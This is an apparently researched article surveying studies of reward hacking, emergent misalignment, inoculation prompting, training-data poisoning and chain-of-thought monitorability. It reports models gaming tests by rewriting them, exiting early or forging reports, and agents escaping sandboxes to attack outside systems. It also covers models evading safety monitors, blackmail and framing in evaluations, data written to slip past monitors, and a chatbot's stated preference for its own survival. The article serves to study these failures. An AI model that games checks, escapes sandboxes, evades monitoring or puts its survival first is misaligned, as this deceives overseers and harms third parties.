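Imitation also seems to have determined how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test to accept anything, which is one of the tricks o4-mini had used. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that found an exploit from reward alone, changed the puzzle instead. In one case, it couldn't reach the target of 57, so it changed the target to 175, which it could reach. It made similar changes on about 60% of puzzles.

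Another experiment kept the SFT set at 2,000 examples and varied the share that showed cheating. A small Llama model ended up cheating about 80% of the time whether that share was 5, 10 or 20%, and a higher share mainly made it start sooner. Qwen2.5-3B ended up cheating about 19% of the time when the share was 5%, and around 50% when it was higher. The same model reached 60% with no SFT. That comparison is between separate experiments, but it suggests that good demonstrations can protect a model that would otherwise discover an exploit, even when a few bad ones are mixed in.

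The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a set of programming problems the models hadn't trained on. The researchers showed the models up to three tests per problem and used another language model to identify solutions that merely hardcoded the visible answers. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of cheats was as follows.

| Model | Before the experiment | After SFT and reward training |
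|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

Qwen3-8B's cheating rate on HumanEval rose from 3% after SFT to 17% after reward training. Its method also changed, from rewriting the test to hardcoding answers. The percentages are approximate, because the judge's labels agreed only moderately to substantially with human annotators' labels.

Developers who can't check their demonstrations in advance can penalise cheating during reward training. In this puzzle, a program can detect cheating by comparing the files before and after. Larger penalties reduced cheating on HumanEval, where the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 38% to 15%. Strictly telling the model not to touch the test also suppressed cheating, but the model stopped solving puzzles altogether.

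Imitation accounted for part of the cheating in the experiment, but the model copied it from a teacher that had itself been trained with reward. In Thaman's benchmark, o4-mini used exploits in 8.4% of runs. Human demonstrations can also contain cheating, so filtering matters whether a person or a model wrote them. A filter works only if it checks whether the task was actually done.

### From 0.8% to 62.8%

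Cheating rates vary far more among current models than among the DeepSeek siblings. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker reports how often agents from 20 models cheat during ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) says the test covers 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

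| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6 to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

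Gray Swan's broad definition includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, so its rates can't be compared directly with Thaman's. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 MB that another team was still using. Gray Swan's estimates are also imprecise, with an interval for Claude Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%, but this imprecision is far too small to explain a range from under 1% to over 60%.

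Cheating probably doesn't depend only on how much reward training a model has received. If it did, GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate would mean it had received very little, which is hard to believe of one of the strongest models available, from the company that made reward-trained reasoning a commercial product. Changes within companies also suggest that other factors matter. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and Google's best Gemini 4 model cheats far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It would be surprising if either company had achieved this by cutting back on reward training, when the industry has been increasing it.

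How a company does reward training can matter more than how much it does. According to the earlier equation for the spread of an exploit, doubling the training makes cheating more common if the exploit earns more reward than honest work, but rarer if good checks make it earn less. Two companies could therefore use the same amount of reward training and end up at opposite ends of Gray Swan's table. They may also differ in how well they filter demonstrations, as the number puzzle suggests, and in the safety training they add.

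In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute studied cheating in its tests of models' hacking ability. It used an automated monitor to find runs in which a model broke the rules or went outside the task, and it treats the counts as lower bounds. All five models tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The institute concluded that cheating depends largely on the training techniques used, including alignment training, and not only on ability.

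Training methods probably don't explain the full range of cheating rates in Gray Swan's results. The models also differ in ability, and a weaker one may cheat because it can't do the task honestly. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, belongs to a line that Google designs for speed and low cost. Gray Swan doesn't compare models before and after reward training, so its figures can't show how much any one technique contributed.

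A low cheating score may also mean that a model has learned to do the work properly, or that it detects signs of a test and predicts that honesty will score well. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't memorise them, but a model could still detect that it is being tested. Faisal recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, while about 1,200 of them exchanged messages about how to deceive the scorer. GPT-6.2 Astra came later and may well behave better. Measuring its grader gap would help show whether it is honest or only better at predicting what its graders will reward.

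## When cheating in training spreads to other misconduct

Reward training would be much more dangerous if learning to fool a checker also taught a model other bad habits, because fixing the checker afterwards wouldn't remove them. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to reward hack in the company's own training environments went on to behave badly in unrelated tests. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment exactly, since the company doesn't publish its models' parameters or the details of its training.

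### An open reproduction

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models and tools. They used Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion parameters). The tasks were competition programming problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5% of them. Each environment had three loopholes. A program could exit with a success code before any test ran, return an object that counted as equal to every expected answer, or change the test report to show failures as passes.

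The researchers told the models about these loopholes in one of two ways. In the prompted version, they described the cheats in the instructions and asked the model not to use them. In the other version, they first fine-tuned the model on about 70,000 invented documents describing the cheats, and didn't mention them in the instructions. They also gave a baseline model the same reward training with the loopholes closed.

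The tests for wider misconduct came from Anthropic's study. In one, the model learns that its company is about to install a system that can detect misalignment, and it has information it could use as blackmail to prevent the installation. In another, it works as a trading assistant whose role will grow if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it could invent a violation. Golechha and colleagues found that the original automatic judges sometimes mistook garbled or confused answers from small models for bad intent, so they switched to a stricter judge that flags only clear cases, such as deliberate harm or power-seeking.

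When the prompt described the cheats, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Misconduct beyond cheating appeared much less consistently, and the table shows some of the worst runs.

| Model | How it learned of the cheats | Blackmail test | Framing test | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 1% | 18% | 4.0% |
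| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 18% | 4% | 4.1% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 7% | 27% | 6.4% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 7B | Both | 3% | 71% | 14.8% |

A high overall score can come almost entirely from one test. In the run that scored 12.8%, the model framed its colleague 65% of the time, but its rates on the other three tests with published results were between 2.5 and 5.5%. The rise in that run is also uncertain, because the 7B baseline had itself drifted towards misconduct without any cheating. Olmo 32B, by contrast, clearly misbehaved more than its baseline after document training. When the researchers accidentally combined the prompt with the documents, GPT-OSS 120B's misconduct score fell.

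Some of the misconduct arose without reward. Training on the documents raised the scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reward training, an effect Anthropic had not seen in its own models. Fine-tuning Olmo 32B to imitate insecure code raised its score by about 4 percentage points.

The KL penalty also changed the models' written reasoning. Models trained without it tended to discuss the cheat, while models trained with it more often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then cheated. Wider misconduct was more common in the runs without the penalty, possibly because a model that cheats from memory, without thinking about it, learns less about what kind of agent it is. The evidence comes from very few runs, but it suggests that a penalty meant to keep a model well behaved could also make its reasoning less useful for monitoring.

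Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons why the spread was so much weaker than Anthropic had reported. Small open models may not associate reward hacking with wrongdoing as strongly as Claude does, or may have a weaker sense of being a particular character. They also suspect that a model can easily memorise three loopholes, and that more varied ones would force it to learn a general habit of looking for exploits.

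A more varied experiment doesn't support that last idea. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wide range of coding environments that required different cheats, without telling the models that any cheats existed. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first. They also cheated more in some environments they had never seen. But both scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests of wider misconduct, except that Kimi sometimes failed the blackmail test, as it had before training. The researchers also tried to provoke misconduct by telling GPT-OSS during training that cheating was evil and forbidden. It soon went back to cheating, and its behaviour elsewhere hardly changed.

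Fine-tuning either model on bad examples makes it broadly misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov think their reward training taught the models a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, without changing the models' character. They admit that longer or better-tuned training might have had a larger effect.

### Misconduct in pursuit of a score

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a much larger experiment, in which it trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 of its own production environments that it knew to be hackable. Anthropic thinks its normal training would plausibly have looked like this if it had not invested heavily in preventing and detecting cheating.

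The model learned to cheat, and its misconduct went far beyond fooling tests. In simulated security exercises, it left its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. The checkpoint that training started from never made an unauthorised attack.

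But the same model seemed aligned in tests that had no clear grader and no bad action that would earn a high score. Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research, or wanted reward beyond the current episode. This makes it one of the less ambitious fitness-seekers that Redwood Research describes, though it still did serious harm within a single simulated task.

These results may explain part of the disagreement between the earlier studies. A model that misbehaves only to raise its score has no reason to misbehave on the many tests of character that offer no score. Yudelson and Ivanov's models also misbehaved mainly where the reward was obvious or easy to guess. The Olmo models fit this explanation less well, since framing a colleague doesn't raise their score with a grader. Cheating can therefore probably spread in at least two ways. Some models become willing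 to do harm for a score, while others develop something closer to a bad character.

Anthropic's experiment is strong evidence that reward training on flawed environments can cause serious misconduct, because it compares a model before and after that training. But every environment was hackable, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the flaws and how much from reward training itself.

### The same kind of practice without the loopholes

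Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ran a control that helps separate the two. They first gave GPT-OSS 20B *character training*, which teaches a model to follow a written set of principles. Its constitution had five rules, including one to avoid harm and one never to game an evaluation. The model learned them from synthetic documents, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and rewards from a judge model. One version of the constitution presented the rules as assigned to the model, and another derived them from a broader value. The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules.

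The coding tasks used to measure cheating have tests that contradict the instructions, so a program can pass only by cheating. The prompt tells the model to stop and report such a contradiction. After 50 steps of reward training in hackable environments, the assigned-rules model cheated on 52% of one set of these tasks, and the value-grounded model on 13%.

In the control, the same two models spent 50 steps fixing ordinary software bugs, again for reward. The system restored the tests before grading, so the models gained nothing by editing them. Afterwards, the assigned-rules model cheated in 1 of 204 attempts (0.5%) and the value-grounded model in 13 of 204 (6.4%). On a second set of tasks, both models cheated less than they had before this training.

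The earlier equation for the spread of an exploit predicts roughly this, since reward strengthens honest work where cheating isn't rewarded. For the assigned-rules model, the difference between 0.5% and 52% is far too large to be due to chance in sampling answers. The difference between 6.4% and 13% is less convincing, because the researchers ran the control only once per model. The bug-fixing tasks also differed from the hackable ones in ways other than their loopholes.

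Ordinary practice, used as the control, also had a harmful effect. Both models lied more afterward on a test that pressures models to state things they believe to be false.

| Model | Lying before | After ordinary practice | After rewarded cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| Value-grounded rules | 18.2% | 22.7% | 20.0% |

The assigned-rules model's cheating rate also rose from 23% to 30% on a set of mostly non-coding tasks. So flawed rewards explain most of the cheating on code, but reward training still has side effects when those flaws are removed. The extreme misconduct that "emergent misalignment" usually refers to stayed at or below 0.5% after every form of training, including training that rewarded cheating.

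Character training did little to protect the models from a reward that opposed it. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original GPT-OSS 20B's rate of harmful answers to these requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then and had almost caught up after 120 steps. The rise was slowed about as much in a model whose constitution left out the rule against harm, so that rule did not cause the delay.

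The character-trained models seemed to remember their rules but argue that they didn't apply. They made such an argument in their reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers, for instance that an improvised blade was only a small weapon. The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification. A monitor that reads the reasoning could look for such arguments. After training that rewarded cheating on code, however, monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats on one set of tasks, mainly because those models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

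### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

If cheating spreads because the model comes to see itself as a cheat, presenting the cheating as acceptable might stop the spread. *Inoculation prompting* tries to do this by adding an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method for supervised fine-tuning. For example, it trained models on code that works only on the provided tests, using prompts that asked for such code. The model can then learn to write this code as a way of following the instruction, which should make it less likely to do so when the instruction is absent.

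Inoculation has a different aim in reward training, where the model may go on cheating and developers hope only to keep the cheating from spreading to other misconduct. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and training five models in each condition. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation became more misaligned across a range of evaluations, while models that never learned to cheat did not. Inoculated models, whose prompts had described cheating as acceptable, cheated just as much, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

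Golechha and colleagues didn't get this result. They trained Olmo 7B six times with different instructions about cheating, and the runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of blackmail and framing. But they tested each instruction in only one run, and their KL penalty may have reduced the spread to other misconduct in every run. Jose and Stastny's repeated runs are better evidence, although they come from one model and one environment. Both teams' methods also have a practical problem, because a model with permission to cheat tends to start cheating sooner.

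*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation with two ways of punishing detected cheating in a 4-billion-parameter model. The best interventions performed about as well as training in an environment without loopholes. Unlike punishment, inoculation can work on cheats that nobody has detected.

Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could inoculate a model by teaching it, before reward training starts, that cheating is acceptable. They used about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model seemed convinced, since it defended the idea in debates and approved of its own cheating. Yet after reward training it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in separate runs against 0.25 to 0.36.

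They suspect that pretraining had already linked reward hacking with bad character, and that the documents were too few to break the link. But other documents could create a new one. When a model was trained on documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, and later learned to cheat, it also reasoned that way about ethical questions. Learning to cheat had no such effect on a model that hadn't been trained on those documents. If this explanation is right, reward training teaches the cheating, but the text a model learned to imitate determines much of the other behavior that comes with it.

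Advance inoculation may work better against fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), it lowered misalignment in models fine-tuned on risky advice. The rate fell from 49% to 21% on similar questions and from 41% to 17% on different ones. Inoculation prompts did better on the similar questions and about equally well on the others.

Inoculation can also leave misconduct that standard tests miss. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. They studied only fine-tuning. The effect was weaker, though still present, when the model learned from its own outputs or from examples that included reasoning, and reward training usually has both features. Developers who use inoculation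 therefore need to test their models on prompts that resemble the training environment as well as on ordinary questions.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Claude models had gained access to outside systems in four incidents. Flawed reward training is an obvious possible cause, since the Anthropic model that learned to cheat in training did similar things in simulation.

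Anthropic assessed its four incidents in September. All four took place in exercises built by the same partner, in which a model had to find a hidden piece of text on a target machine. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The models also ran without the security safeguards that released models have. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

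The company describes two faults in the models' behaviour: recklessness (carrying on with a task even when it could cause harm) and biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing). Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, kept writing that it was in a simulation. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same evidence piece by piece. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realised its target was real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from nearby points in the run.

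Anthropic has some evidence that reward training contributed. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. Anthropic also suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to leave their sandboxes more often than others, though it hasn't confirmed this.

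The training records contain milder forms of the same reasoning. In 42% of the Mythos 5 training episodes that a classifier flagged for biased reasoning, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check something. It also sometimes excused bad behaviour because its surroundings were simulated, which was true in training. A model that practises mostly in simulations may learn to assume that it is in one. Reward training would carry this risk even with perfect checkers, because a model can be scored correctly in every simulation and still mistake a real situation for a simulated one.

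But Anthropic found no single root cause, and some of its evidence counts against blaming reward training in general. If training had rewarded biased reasoning, such reasoning should have become more common over time, but in Mythos 5 it fell from 3.4% of training episodes early on to 2.0% late in training. In separate stress tests, where a judge scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, Claude Opus 5's average score improved from about 4.4 early in reward training to 1.7 near the end.

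The effect of reward training depended on the environments used. Anthropic had built some in which the task is impossible and the model earns reward only by accepting failure and not trying to get around the obstacle. It left early versions of these out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. A branch of Mythos 5 trained with more of these environments scored 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both started from a checkpoint that scored 5.2.

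Newer models also did better in most of Anthropic's simulations of the incidents.

| Model | Severely harmful action in a security exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic credits the improvement to better environments and more alignment training, but it didn't test each change separately. The first column probably overstates the danger in ordinary use, because the tests used an automated auditor to draw out bad behaviour. The two newest models took severely harmful actions only when their output correctly identified the situation as a simulation. This is somewhat reassuring, but Mythos 5's output also called its situation a simulation while it was attacking real systems.

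Flawed reward training plausibly contributed to the incidents, but it does not explain them well on its own. Anthropic's production models have all had reward training, yet their behavior differs greatly, and the newest are among the best behaved. The incidents also required the configuration error and the instruction to attack something. All the models in the comparison had learned from reward, so it can't show whether an equally skilled model trained only by imitation would have stopped. An imitator trained on records of security contests, where nearly every machine within reach is a legitimate target, might have made the same assumption as Opus 4.7.

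## What goes wrong in models trained by imitation

One of the best-known misbehaving chatbots seems to have been trained by imitation alone. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and users soon learned its internal code name, Sydney. In a long conversation with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his marriage. It insisted to another user that the year was 2022 and demanded an apology when the user disagreed. It told a student who had published its confidential instructions that it would probably choose its own survival over the student's.

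Byrnes describes Sydney as the result of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. His source is a comment by Gwern Branwen, not a document from Microsoft. If that is right, Sydney did not learn to threaten people through reward. Byrnes thinks Sydney was badly misaligned but in a very human way, unlike the ruthless pursuit of a goal that reward training tends to produce. Jealousy and wounded pride are common in the text people write. Microsoft said at the time that long chats could confuse the model, and that it sometimes matched the tone of the questions. We would expect an imitator to fail this way, because a hostile reply is the most likely continuation of a quarrel, and each hostile reply makes another more likely. Microsoft first tried to fix the problem by capping conversations at five exchanges.

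Imitators also copy people's mistakes. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, but did better on similar questions without a misconception attached. So they had become better at predicting what people write, not worse at facts in general. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained model was only slightly better on these questions than GPT-3.5, and that training on human preferences, a form of reward, then improved it a lot.

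### Learning a whole character

Sydney's outbursts and the false answers resemble things in the data. Other failures are harder to trace, because the model picks up a whole character from examples that show only a small part of one. The usual explanation, called the *persona account*, is that working out what sort of person is writing helps a model predict the next word, so pretraining gives it some ability to represent many kinds of author. Fine-tuning on narrow examples then changes which kind of author the model writes as, and that author's opinions extend to subjects outside the examples.

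For an ideal statistician, the size of this shift follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose there are two possible authors of some code, one malicious and one honest, and the training examples are requests $x_i$ with answers $y_i$. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{examples})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{honest})} \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{malicious})}{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{honest})}.$$

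Suppose a malicious programmer puts a security hole in half of all answers, and an honest one does so by accident in 1%. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 50. If those odds start at one to a million, four insecure answers raise them to about six to one.

A harmless experiment shows the same kind of shift. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 now-obsolete names from an American book of 1838. The model then adopted a 19th-century persona on other subjects. Most authors who use those names lived in the 19th century, so a good reader would also infer that the answers came from that period.

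On this account, Byrnes's expectation that imitators will follow "the human distribution" is less reassuring. A commenter pointed out that pretraining data include the notebooks of sociopaths and stories about deliberately strange aliens. A model that learned from all of them has learned to imitate some very unpleasant characters, and the data alone don't determine which character it will play.

### Insecure code

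The insecure code experiment by Betley, Warncke and colleagues is the best-known test of this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The dataset excluded examples that discussed security or used suspicious names. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

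The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a set of 48 questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably the fairer figure. GPT-4.1, a more capable model, reached about 50% on the selected questions.

Two control datasets show that the code itself didn't cause this. In one, the assistant answered the same kind of request with secure code. In the other, it wrote the insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Neither dataset made the model notably misaligned. The persona account predicts the second result well. A helpful teacher and a malicious programmer are about equally likely to write insecure code for someone who asks for it, so each example leaves the odds between the two personas nearly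 unchanged.

The account is less accurate about the size of the effect. Thousands of examples at 50 to 1 should leave an ideal statistician certain that the author is malicious, yet GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers most of the time and refused most harmful requests. So fine-tuning evidently doesn't update a network the way Bayes' rule updates a belief. Some evidence from inside the network still supports the general idea. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that is strongest on text by morally dubious characters. The pattern grew stronger in models that became broadly misaligned, and the researchers could raise or lower the misconduct by adding or subtracting the pattern.

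The insecure-code experiment used no environment reward. GPT-4o had already been trained on human preferences, but Betley and colleagues also saw the effect in a base model, so it doesn't require that earlier training. Imitation can therefore produce emergent misalignment by itself. Every training example in this experiment was bad, but Miles Wang and colleagues also found the effect when only some of the examples were.

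### Reading about misconduct

Text can also change a model's conduct by describing a behaviour without showing it. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with two sets of invented documents about Anthropic's model Claude. One set describes Claude as driven to maximise reward and often gaming its tasks, while the other says it follows the user's intent and never games them. Both sets mention reward hacking about equally often, and neither contains an example of it. The researchers continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited gaming, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone with known faults.

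| Model and measure | No documents | "Claude games its tasks" | "Claude never does" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest model, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Even the reassuring documents made the models reason about reward a little more. The researchers think this is because some of those documents argued that serving the user is the best way to earn reward. Unexpectedly, one mid-sized model didn't hack more after the first set of documents. The worst behaviour they tested, replacing the function that grades a program, stayed very rare. The Haiku model tried it in 0.09% of cases after the first set and 0.02% without documents.

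More realistic training afterwards removed most of the harm. Attempts to replace the grader fell to zero or nearly zero, and the extra deception disappeared except for a small rise under one method. Some flattery and milder gaming remained, more after reward training on human preferences than after SFT. Hu and colleagues think this is because SFT trains the model on text written elsewhere, while reward training works with what the model already produces.

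The two sets of documents contained 92 million and 150 million tokens, all on one subject, so the experiment is weak evidence of how scattered articles on AI cheating in ordinary web text affect a model. The effect was in the same direction as in the UK AI Security Institute's runs, where documents about cheats raised two models' misconduct scores before any reward training.

### Data that pass inspection

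All these failures came from text that a careful reader could have flagged, at least in hindsight. Two results from late 2026 give less reason to rely on readers catching such text.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested how much a developer can rely on screening its training data. They asked a Claude model to write data that would misalign a small research model and get past a monitor like those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by placing the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude, Anthropic has other defences besides screening, and nobody deployed the resulting models. Still, the result shows that text can pass a monitor and teach a model misconduct. It also fits the persona account, since characters are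 normally found in fiction. The study didn't measure how often such text occurs by accident.

The other result comes from *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), which reports cases where adding clean data made bad data take effect. Developers normally expect clean data to dilute bad data. In each experiment, the suspect examples shared a feature, such as a particular user name, and the researchers tested whether the model showed an unwanted trait when that feature was present. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

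| Suspect examples | Trait | Suspect examples alone | Mixed with clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a model told to speak German | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Archaic bird names | 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reward-hacking transcripts with an inoculation prompt | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |

The lists contained no German. Every training set in the third experiment had 970 examples, so the most harmful mixture had only a fifth as many reward-hacking examples as the pure set. The untrained model's rate was about 7%, so training on the pure set didn't raise it. Under an ordinary assistant prompt the rate didn't rise, so a standard test would have missed the change. This matches the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and Betley found in inoculated models.

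Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. When every example has the same task and the same identifying feature, nothing in the data separates the two, and training tends to attach the trait to the task. In clean examples of that task, the task appears without the trait, so adding them leads the model to attach the trait to the feature instead. Neither unrelated clean data nor longer training on the suspect lists alone produced the effect.

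The experiments used small models and data arranged to have this structure. But they cast doubt on checking a dataset by training on it separately and seeing whether anything bad happens, because whether a set of examples is dangerous can depend on what else is in the training mixture.

### Which training keeps reasoning readable

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they act, and developers monitor it for signs of misconduct. Most people would expect imitation to be clearly safer here. Byrnes argues that imitating human text necessarily produces readable reasoning, whereas reward training usually scores only the answer, so nothing in it keeps the reasoning from drifting into a code people can't read. Because models still reason in mostly ordinary words, Byrnes infers that most of their ability comes from imitation. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has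 made the reverse inference, arguing that because most of the ability comes from imitation, the reasoning is readable and will stay so for a while, unless training methods change in some important way.

As a commenter told Byrnes, a chain of thought can be in good English and still be incomplete, or leave out what really drove the answer. Byrnes accepted this objection and claimed only that reward can't have completely transformed a model that still reasons in English. For safety, *monitorability* is a more useful property than readability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

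One common score for this multiplies two rates:

$$\text{score} = \text{share of real cases caught} \times \text{share of innocent cases cleared}.$$

A monitor that catches 80% of cheats and wrongly flags 10% of honest runs scores $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, while one that flags every run scores zero.

OpenAI measured monitorability throughout two of its frontier reward-training runs, using 13 evaluations with 24 environments. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI suggests that reasoning learned from reward should be informative because training selects for chains of thought that help the model reach a high-scoring answer, and these tend to contain the thinking that matters for that answer. However, this evidence comes from only two runs, and OpenAI doesn't rule out a decline in much larger ones.

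In February 2026, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju repeated the measurement in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, using two small open models and different kinds of practice task. They planted hints in the questions and tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a hint had swayed the model. Averaged over both models, the score rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 steps, depending on the tasks. These gains are somewhat overstated because they come from the best checkpoint in that period. Practice at following precise instructions helped most and science questions least. Over the next 500 steps, the change ranged from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.09.

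The result is less reassuring for two reasons. First, models trained on hard problems ended up with an average score of 0.21, against 0.39 for those trained on easy ones. Developers increasingly use reward training on hard problems, where exploits also spread fastest. Second, as monitorability rose, attention to the question increased and attention from the answer to the reasoning often decreased, so a model could score well even if its answer depended little on what it had written. A separate test altered the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. Its results mostly agreed with the main score for one model but less consistently for the other.

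The evidence on pretraining goes against imitation. OpenAI trained a family of models with pretraining budgets that differed by a factor of 100, then gave each the same kind of reward training. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could reach similar ability to a large model that reasoned little, and was easier to monitor. A larger network does more calculation for each token it writes, so more of the work can happen without appearing in the text. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them didn't fit the trend.

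Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, connected this to the imitation objective itself. They used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In terms of the cross-entropy loss $L$ over $T$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/T},$$

so a fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 nats per token lowers perplexity from 7.4 to 6.7. They found that base models with lower perplexity are better at solving problems without written reasoning. Some changes of architecture had the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a collection of evidence from several sources also shows a strong correlation between the two.

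Pretraining is designed to lower perplexity, so as a model gets better at imitation, it needs to write down less of its reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. If a developer replaced some reward training with better pretraining and reached the same ability, the model might well cheat less but be harder to catch when it did. Nobody has tested this substitution directly.

The trend is already visible in released systems. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

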